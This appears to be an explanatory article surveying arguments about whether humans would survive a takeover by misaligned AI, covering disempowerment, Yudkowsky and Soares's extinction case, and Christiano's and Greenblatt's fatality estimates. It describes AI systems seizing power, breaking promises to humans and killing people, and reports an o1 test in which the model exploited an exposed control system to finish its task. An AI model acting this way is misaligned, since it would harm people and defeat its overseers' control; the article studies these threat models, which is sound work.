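# Human survival under misaligned AI: outcomes short of extinction

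## What it means to survive without control

Survival without control means that people stay alive while artificial intelligence (AI) with goals that nobody intended holds most of the power. For example, a family might live in a warm flat, eat food that machines grow, and see a machine doctor when someone falls ill. The parents might vote for a city council that decides matters such as street names and bus stops. But neither the council nor any other human institution would have a say in how much land the AI systems take for power plants, what they build with the electricity, or whether they keep feeding the city.

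An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems seize effectively all power, against human wishes. Humanity is disempowered when it loses meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not people live well. Extinction means that no people remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this strictly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. Many arguments about these outcomes concern superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task.

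In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. First, some systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Developers may want such systems, or training may happen to produce them. Second, almost any goal gives a system some reason to acquire money, computers and energy, because they help achieve it. Experts disagree about how seriously to take this. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on AI, has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while his co-winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously. Bales doubts that AI systems will seek unlimited power, but he assumes they will gain a great deal of it so that he can ask what would then happen to people.

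### Between extinction and a good future

The idea that humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything predates the current debate about AI. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation stands but has locked itself into a terrible form with little or no value. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these dystopias into those that nobody living there wants, those that some people want, and those that most or all want.

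According to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord credits the underlying concept to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks covered both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic limiting of its potential. It divided these risks into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that end intelligent life. In "crunches", human life continues but never develops much further. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow range of what would have been possible and desirable. In "whimpers", such a civilisation slowly loses the things people value. Bostrom listed a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks.

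Neither scheme exactly matches survival without control. A human dictator could impose an unrecoverable dystopia without any misaligned AI. Conversely, the family in the warm flat might have a life well worth living, and people hold different moral views on whether their world would still be a catastrophe.

Writers often treat disempowerment and extinction as one outcome, though they are quite different futures. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, for example, argues that AI will lead to "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", by 2100. Vladimir Nesov, in *Levels of Doom*, thinks this habit makes people argue past each other. Replying that AI would spare humanity answers the claim about extinction, but many of the same arguments still point to disempowerment. Plenty of people also think "disempowerment" describes a good future, because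 they feel that they have little power today and are doing fine. Nesov sets a higher bar for a good future: biological humans would have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings if they chose to, with no hard ceiling on how much they could matter in the long run.

### How control goes, how people live, and whether the loss can be undone

Futures in which humans survive without control differ in three ways: how humans lost control, how well people live afterwards, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Humans could lose control through an AI takeover or through gradual disempowerment, in which they lose influence through many small handovers to AI without any seizure of power. A group of people could also use AI to seize power over everyone else, but that case falls outside this category because humans would still be in charge. The three features can combine in almost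 any way. For example, people could live comfortably or go hungry after either a violent takeover or a peaceful handover.

Most writing on loss of control is about whether people can constrain what an AI system does. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) prefer to ask whether people can get what they care about. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and any claim about it has to specify who has it and at what level. The family in the flat controls its dinner and its street names, even though humanity as a whole, in the same world, does not control its energy supply. Chin and colleagues also observe that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough, and that AI far below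 superintelligence can cause a partial loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki give the most exact answer to the third question. In their account, surviving humans are permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic means of restoring it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary interruption of human control is enough. Influence requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but it does not require them to supervise every machine.

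They keep two quantities apart to make the point. The first, H, describes how much agency humans have at a given moment, from 0 (none that is meaningful) to 1 (strong influence). The second, Q, is the probability that humans keep or regain meaningful agency, given that some hazardous AI process F occurs. If E stands for permanent loss of agency, then

P(E | F) = 1 − Q.

Suppose that in some future year H is close to 0, but people still run a few chip factories and understand the machines well enough to have an even chance of regaining their influence, so Q is about 0.5. These people have lost control, but perhaps not permanently. Even if they have not recovered by some later date, showing that the loss is permanent would require explaining why recovery has become impossible.

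The problem with this definition is the word "realistic". Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that H is not a calibrated scale and has no universal threshold, so two observers could agree on every fact about a society and still disagree about whether it has passed the point of no return, after which humans can no longer regain control. That point may come before anyone notices a loss.

### Five kinds of outcome

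The futures that writers describe fall roughly into five kinds. The boundaries are loose, and a real outcome might mix several of them.

A small remnant might live on in a reserve. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises 12 scenarios for life with advanced AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The remnant could also be data. One suggestion in the discussion beneath Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that an AI might scan everyone and rebuild them, physically or as software, at a more convenient time. It might do so because very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers could make Earth uninhabitable, and storing people may take fewer resources than keeping the planet habitable for them. An AI that devoted fewer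 resources to humans could skip the scanning and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would die, so this would be an extinction by the strict biological definition, at least until the restart. Whether a rebuilt person would be the same person is also disputed. One commenter, writing about the revival of frozen brains, regarded a being with the same memories as more like a twin.

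Nesov considers it likely that, if AI development continues on its present path, people will prosper but have no say in what happens. They would live very well on a tiny share of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Nesov puts the endowment at about 4 billion galaxies, and the AI systems would get the rest of it. The argument assumes that the AI has a weak reason to keep people alive, enough for it to spend a tiny share of its resources on them, and that people are useless to it. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humans. No one could grow to match the strongest AI systems, because people would not have the matter this requires, and the human share would shrink further in the very distant future as usable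 resources run out everywhere. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario is a more everyday example, in which everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules and most people think this is a good thing.

In other work, people survive because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes four situations, each worse for humans than the one before. In the first, people can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence. In the second, it is too strong to sanction but has to compete with rivals for human output. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. The middle cases show most clearly how people might be ruled and taxed for what they produce. An AI might, for example, govern a farming region and take a third of every harvest, leaving the rest because starving farmers would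 grow nothing next year. How much these people keep depends on their leverage, which is what they can withhold from the AI, or the harm they can do to it, when the two sides settle terms. If machines come to farm better than people do, withholding crops will no longer give people leverage.

People might also keep every formal power they have now while AI steers how they use it. A minister might still sign each order, but an AI system would have written the options, the forecasts attached to them and most of the news the minister read that morning. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how delegation could lead here through steps that each look reasonable, leaving people with formal authority after they have lost real influence. In Tegmark's extreme version, the "protector god", an AI intervenes only in ways that preserve the human feeling of control, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists.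 This outcome is unusually hard to identify from within, because people would probably report feeling free in surveys whether or not AI was steering them.

The last kind is a damaged world after a partial or failed takeover. Suppose that AI systems attack, people shut down most of the data centres, and the fighting wrecks power grids and ports across several continents. If some AI systems still hold the territory and industry that matter, the survivors live without control. Alternatively, the AI systems might be gone and nobody might control much. This second case is borderline because no misaligned AI holds power, but it fits the remark by Chin and colleagues that people can lose control through disruption alone. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a collapse that societies can rebuild from may leave people permanently disempowered.

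### Power over people and power to do things

Bales distinguishes three losses that humans could suffer in these outcomes. The first involves power over people, which one party has when it can get another to do what they would not otherwise do. Such power can be benign, as when an honourable basketball coach decides the team's training and positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. When it is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination. The second loss involves power to do things, which is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. AI systems would incapacitate people by undermining their capacity to find food and shelter, make friends and build a decent life. The third is disenfranchisement, which humanity suffers to the extent that it has no influence over the shape of civilisation. The family in the flat is disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated, while the inhabitants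 of the zoo have probably suffered all three losses.

One side can gain power to do things without another side losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain as well. One side's gain has to be another's loss only when the power is domination, which requires someone to dominate. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, that money and energy help with most goals, concerns power to do things. Concluding from this that humans will lose power confuses the two meanings. An argument for human disempowerment must also explain how AI systems would get their power or what they would do with it.

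Bales considers two ways to fill the gap. In the first, AI systems seek power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting systems down and building rivals. This works only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to profit from their work or fear their resistance. If AI improves gradually, it may pass through the zone at some point. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to subdue humanity would already have no use for it. Even inside the zone, a cautious system might prefer to trade rather than use force, because people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.

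The other way involves competition for resources and doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. It depends largely on the scope of an AI's goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. It may take what people need to live even if they neither threaten nor help it. Bales also describes a milder result, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. This could happen if the AI systems had some slight concern for human welfare, or if weapons were so destructive that taking Earth was not worth the risk of retaliation. Humans would run their own planet but have no part in the wider civilisation, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word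 for that.

Bales concludes that people would lose power in the most drastic ways only if AI systems became much more capable than people, had goals of enormous scope, and could achieve those goals better by taking what they need than by trading for it. Bales considers the case for disempowerment relatively strong if these assumptions hold, but finds the existing arguments for them speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

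This conclusion seems right for takeover, but it is less convincing for the slower route, because Bales sets aside the possibility that many systems, each with modest goals, might together crowd people out. Bales writes that modelling this would take a separate paper.

Greater strength in an AI would raise some risks and lower others. A superintelligence well beyond the Goldilocks zone would have little reason to rule people, because it would not need their work or fear their anger. It would also have one less reason not to harm them.

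## The view that a takeover would leave almost no one alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence with no use for people would kill nearly all of them, though not out of malice. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book argues that humanity would by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a short post by Soares, explains why people would then die, gathering arguments he considered old and fairly obvious.

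### The argument from indifference

Soares assumes an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life, can achieve its goals better with more resources, and is powerful enough to take what it wants. Soares explains why such an AI would kill people by quoting Yudkowsky: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

The first resource the AI could use is the energy in living matter. Soares estimates that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that this figure comes from memory and an old calculation. The gain would be tiny by cosmic standards, but getting it early might let the AI think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Distant galaxies are steadily passing out of reach, so probes that leave sooner can reach more of them.

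Soares thinks an indifferent AI would not leave people in peace just because it could mine asteroids. Space holds far more energy than Earth does, but the AI could take both. It would harvest the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used, just as a logging company that owns a vast forest will still fell the last hectare if the timber more than pays for the work. The AI could also destroy the biosphere without touching it. If it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, Earth will freeze.

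Could the AI leave a gap in the sphere for Earth? Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), works out what this would cost. Earth catches a share of the Sun's light equal to the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit. With Earth's radius r at 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun at 150 billion metres, the share is

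πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect the gift. There are more possible ways to spend $77 than even Arnault could pay for, so Arnault's own wishes decide which of them happen.

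Yudkowsky was answering advocates of fast AI development who had argued that the solar system is big enough for superintelligences to leave Earth alone. The size of the solar system matters very little. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would power everyone's body. An AI that wanted people alive could therefore support them even in a much smaller solar system, and the size of this one gives an AI that doesn't care about people no reason to keep them alive.

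Soares also expects deaths for a reason that would apply even if people had nothing the AI wanted. Having just built one superintelligence, humanity might build a second that could challenge the first, even if people alone could not. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to secure every factory and power plant against an unknown rival, or to run surveillance that catches every secret project while clever people try to evade it.

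One commenter replied that a mature AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that their compute would use little energy compared with the person's body. This seems right for the long run, when robots are plentiful, but less so for the first weeks after a takeover, when the AI might have few machines and people might still have working data centres. The risk of a rival is therefore probably a stronger reason for the AI to kill people early than to kill them later.

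### Cows, horses and trade

People often object that humans keep many cows despite being mostly indifferent to them. Soares replies that cows survive because nobody can yet take a cow apart and build something more useful from the pieces. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and if they succeed, the number of cows might drop sharply. A sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment, and would then have no reason to go on trading with the person. To survive by being useful, people would have to be more useful than anything else the AI could make from the same matter.

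In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910 as substitutes replaced horses. Horses were still useful for some farm work, for sport, and for rides that rich people would pay for. The fall would have been steeper if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper to keep, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Most remaining horses are kept because people like them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would survive only if they stayed useful or if the AI cared about them, and they expect technology to remove the first possibility.

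On its own, the horse analogy supports a smaller catastrophe than they predict. If the human population fell by 80 percent from 8 billion, 1.6 billion people would still be alive. To conclude that almost no one would survive, one must also assume that the AI would find a better substitute for everything people do and would not be fond of any of them.

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect trade between unequal partners. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Instead, Freedonia could make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania could make 45 hot dogs, and they could swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each would end up with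 the same food as before, but Freedonia would work only 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both would gain even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading and assumes that both countries will continue to exist either way. It leaves out the possibility that one country takes the other's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always profit more from Native Americans' labour than from taking their land. Trade would protect people from an indifferent superintelligence only if they could turn their sunlight into more of what it wants than it could make from the same sunlight itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd.

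Under the heading *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that law might not protect people where trade fails to. AI systems might need property rights to deal with one another, but they could respect each other's property and ignore ours, much as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AI systems might also establish trust in ways that people can't, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to act for both of them. People could not take part in such arrangements because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trap.

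People might instead try to bargain with the AI while they could still shut it down. They would let it grow into a superintelligence in return for a promised share of the universe. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the supplement, compares this to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent, and sellers who notice that the buyer can't tell will offer broken cars. Similarly, people cannot tell an AI that would keep its word from one that would not. An AI that knows this gains nothing by being the kind that keeps its word, because people would have released it either way. Once it was a superintelligence, nobody could punish it for breaking the deal.

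MIRI researchers have shown that this kind of trust is possible in principle. They wrote programs that could read each other's code, including one called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code differs. Two superintelligences might make binding deals in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people could make such deals with an AI, because people cannot read its mind well enough to know what it will become.

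### Why the AI would not stop at enough

So far the argument has assumed that the AI always wants more. An AI that could do everything it cared about with the output of one nuclear power plant would have little reason to capture the Sun. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, considers this possibility. Some desires do have a limit. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but won't go on to hoard oxygen. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many goals, and one goal without a limit is enough to make it want everything. Even a goal that looks finished can absorb more resources. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking the car's colour and build defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

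Yudkowsky adds that AI companies would not settle for a modest AI. If a system escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, its developer would call it a failure and build another. As evidence that training produces tenacity, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a fresh copy of the software with a command that printed the text. Making an AI lazy may not help either, because a lazy worker might well build a tireless servant if given the chance, as the supplement notes in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*.

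The o1 episode is good evidence that a model trained on hard problems will look for unexpected ways to solve them, but much weaker evidence that it will have unlimited goals, because o1 was finishing a small, assigned task. Bales's point is that the danger depends on the scope of an AI's goals, and one test of persistence cannot show how wide that scope will be.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most people to die even if the AI wants only a few solar systems, because its work would begin on Earth. The simplest way to reach other stars is to start with nearby metal and energy, and this industrial expansion could make the planet uninhabitable before the AI had what it wanted. They compare people to chimpanzees, which are endangered because humans want the land and timber in their habitat, even though many humans try to protect them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. Leaving people alone would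 take a small amount of the AI's resources, so it would still need a reason to do it.

### What Soares and Yudkowsky concede

Despite the title of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to be certain that AI would kill everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely", and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They argue that the warning would still have been right even if a brilliant doctor saved the friend, perhaps leaving them paralysed from the neck down.

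The survival stories that Yudkowsky and Soares take most seriously are strange. An AI might preserve human brains, or keep a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they say the most plausible story they know is that the AI's probes might meet a distant alien civilisation that wants to buy a copy of the record of Earth. The aliens might then run digital humans in a kind of zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares do not count this as a happy ending. The thought that the AI itself might flourish would not console them either. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they predict that the AI's future would look horrifying even to someone who welcomes very alien ways of life.

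Soares conceded more in the comments on the 2023 post. He agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said he could not confidently rule out a small future for humanity, whether in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or even around a star of its own. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans, but if it acted on this by building an improved imitation of humanity, he would still say it had killed us. He thought it improbable that the original humans would live on, confined to the solar system with simple technology.

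Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as dying. Someone who thinks that a stored and revived person has survived could accept much of what Soares expects and still reject the book's title. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies, so a warning of near-certain death should itself be true. Soares was mainly concerned with the galaxies and admitted to having thought little about exactly what would happen to people after a takeover. That is a reason to put less weight on Soares's confidence in the prediction, though it doesn't weaken the argument about an indifferent AI.

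### The premise that the AI cares nothing for people

All of this reasoning assumes that the AI doesn't care about humans. After several exchanges with critics, Soares added a note to the post saying it was about an AI "truly indifferent to humanity", and acknowledged that the case for expecting everyone to die also needs the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. In a 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he likewise said that people tend to die as a side effect if powerful AI systems don't care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight states the same condition.

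The risk of extinction depends heavily on how likely the AI is to be indifferent to people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader accepts every step above and gives a 95 percent chance that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone. If the reader is also 90 percent sure that the AI would be indifferent, the chance that everyone dies this way is about 86 percent. If the reader puts the chance of indifference at 50 percent, the figure drops to about 48 percent. Any further risk would have to come from AI systems that cared somewhat about people and killed them anyway, perhaps during a war.

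A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last two questions concern whether a takeover happens. The difficulty of alignment also affects what happens after a takeover, since a failed attempt at alignment might still leave an AI with some slight concern for people.

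Soares doubts that a misaligned AI would care about humans even a little, and considers making it do so almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that slight concern of the wrong kind could also end badly, for instance if the AI kept people alive but edited them to suit its tastes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's post that sparing people would require the AI to give up so little that even a faint preference for or against sparing them would outweigh whatever it could gain from their resources.

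## The view that a takeover would leave many people alive

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, argues that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. In his comment beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, he still guessed that a takeover would kill billions of people about half the time, and complained that Soares had not explained why the chance was nearer 50 percent than 1 percent.

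### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano thinks damage from industrial expansion is a more plausible and more important cause of death than a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to slow its expansion, and he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If growth were as fast as MIRI pictures, which he thinks is implausible, the delay would be even shorter, perhaps hours or days.

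A month matters so little because the cosmic endowment is so large. Nesov, in a comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, estimates that every few years of delay puts one more galaxy out of reach for good. If "a few" means three, a month's delay loses 1/36 of a galaxy out of 4 billion:

(1/36) / (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²,

or about seven parts in a trillion. Christiano's own range is between a billionth and a trillionth of long-run resources. Even a full year's delay would cost less than a tenth of a billionth.

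Christiano argues that the other gains from killing people are also tiny. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with the loss from the delay. People might also fight back or build a rival, but he argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security.

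A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. Societies spend far more than that on protecting landscapes, or on respecting gods that hardly anyone still believes in. An AI that cared about people as little as most of us care about those gods might therefore still spare us. People disagree about whether a misaligned AI would have any reason to do so, either because of its own preferences or because someone else would offer it something in return.

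Ryan Greenblatt makes much the same argument about how few resources an AI would give up by sparing people in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by his employer, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. One reader of the LessWrong copy objected that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a slight share of your resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. A month's delay may lose an AI only a tiny fraction of the resources it could otherwise have, but 1/36 of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is still nearly 3 billion stars. An AI might always find a use for those stars that it preferred to keeping people alive.

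Greenblatt answered that he means a kind of caring in which an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it had, even after learning how vast its resources were. He thinks people often care in this way, since few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. But he agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of all matter would not keep people alive, however little that took. This seems like an important limit on the argument that sparing people would take few resources. The argument shows that an AI could easily spare them, but whether it would do so depends on how its preferences work as well as on how strong they are.

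### Why billions might die anyway

Christiano's calculation applies to an AI that already has secure control and plenty of time. He thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is war between several powerful AI systems. An AI without rivals loses almost nothing by delaying, but one with rivals could lose a great deal. Suppose that two AIs have equal amounts of industry and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops for a month to move people to safety, the other becomes twice as large, and the AI that stopped falls from a half of the total to a third, losing a sixth rather than a billionth. The two could avoid this by agreeing to stop together, so the danger comes from AIs that compete and cannot coordinate. Greenblatt lists this kind of race as one of three conditions under which a small motivation to keep people alive would not be enough.

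Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, Christiano's main reason for expecting mass death mostly no longer applies, and Soares's more pessimistic picture of AI development is in this respect better for human survival.

Another of Greenblatt's conditions concerns impatience. If an AI valued everything 1 percent less for each month it had to wait, it would lose ten million times more from a month's delay than from a loss of one part in a billion. Greenblatt thinks a small motivation to spare humans would start to fail if a month's delay lost the AI more than about one part in a million. He adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would place much less value on what it gained by the time it had taken over, so it would have more reason to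 accept a deal from humans instead.

The third condition is that the AI never gets round to it. Someone might be willing to pay a penny to save a stranger's lost photographs, but never do so because finding the stranger takes an afternoon. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing goals that are tiny, take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, since it would already be managing many details. He considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

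Christiano also worries that a weak AI might kill people to win. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat, or it might have no other way to make them harmless. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity, with more deaths if the AI is weaker. Failed attempts could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from releasing a pandemic.

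Greenblatt's main reason for not giving a higher estimate of these deaths is that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because bloodshed would make them less likely to succeed. Several readers were unconvinced, because coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign buyers for the country's exports, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt replied that killing can be a mistake even for an AI that has no use for people. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an AI takeover, the AI gains power gradually. Greenblatt thinks an early massacre would only have provoked a stronger response, and that by the end, killing people made almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over. Another reader suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

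Finally, an AI's goals might conflict with human survival for reasons other than a general desire for resources. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, one that is in a hurry to colonise space, and one that doesn't like humans very much. He thought all of these dangers, including war between AIs and killing by weak AIs, were more likely to cause human extinction than the total indifference Soares described.

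Christiano's more recent statements still leave room for survivors. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. In a Toronto lecture that November, he said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). That remark combines the chance of a takeover with the danger of dying in one. He now puts the chance of a takeover in the coming year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent (interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

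### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tries to estimate numerically what would happen to the people alive at the time of an AI takeover, assuming one occurs. He warns that his notes are "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gives enough of the arithmetic for readers to substitute their own guesses. He counts as dead some people whose bodies survive, such as anyone an AI rewired without consent into a completely different person. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

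He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that the motivation exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motivation, meaning that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. This would probably overcome most of the obstacles, so he cuts the failure rate from 20 to 15 percent. The risk falls a little more because the AI might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

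The remaining risk comes from AIs that actively want to kill or transform people, and from the takeover itself. Greenblatt gives active motives a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. Such motives could arise, for example, if humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it ends up with strange preferences about them. He thinks that if expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

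Adding 15, 4 and 5 gives 24 percent, which he rounds to a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that all these causes together kill about 35 percent of people on average. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

The figure that matters most is the 85 percent. To see how much depends on it, let m be the chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to spare people. Greenblatt believes that expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no such motivation. Suppose also that everyone dies in about a tenth of the cases where it does have one, because of active motives or the takeover itself. Then, as a simplified version of his estimate,

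extinction = (1 − m) + 0.1m

expected deaths = extinction + 0.35 × (1 − extinction).

With m at 85 percent, this comes very close to his own totals. Lower values give quite different results:

| Chance of at least a small motivation (m) | Chance of extinction | Expected share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 24% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 15% | 87% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |

The last two rows use the range that one commenter on Greenblatt's notes defended. The commenter agreed with the basic argument but put the chance of the AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Most of that came from the possibility that aliens might one day pay for living humans. The commenter put only about 1 percent on the AI caring because of its own preferences, since making an AI care about people in the right way would require alignment to go so well that there would probably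 be no takeover.

Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Greenblatt's reasoning and still reach a conclusion close to Yudkowsky and Soares's, because calculations about galaxies can't establish how likely an AI is to be indifferent to humans.

Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In 2023, in a comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later cut this to about 20 percent. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he became somewhat more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. He thought there was a 35 percent chance that the AI would care enough about people for its own reasons, and a 75 percent chance that what others offered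 in return would be a sufficient incentive for an AI open to such deals. If these were independent and every AI was open to deals, there would be about an 84 percent chance that at least one would hold, but he acknowledged that they are correlated, so the true figure should be lower. It seems best to treat all of these numbers as clear statements of judgement, since a few conversations can shift them by ten points or more.

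A different criticism is that an average death toll of half of humanity is misleading because Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a set of posts from 2026, expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. Levin argues that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Societies also tend to hold up under attack until their armies, hospitals and power grids fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, so few end with half the passengers dead. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

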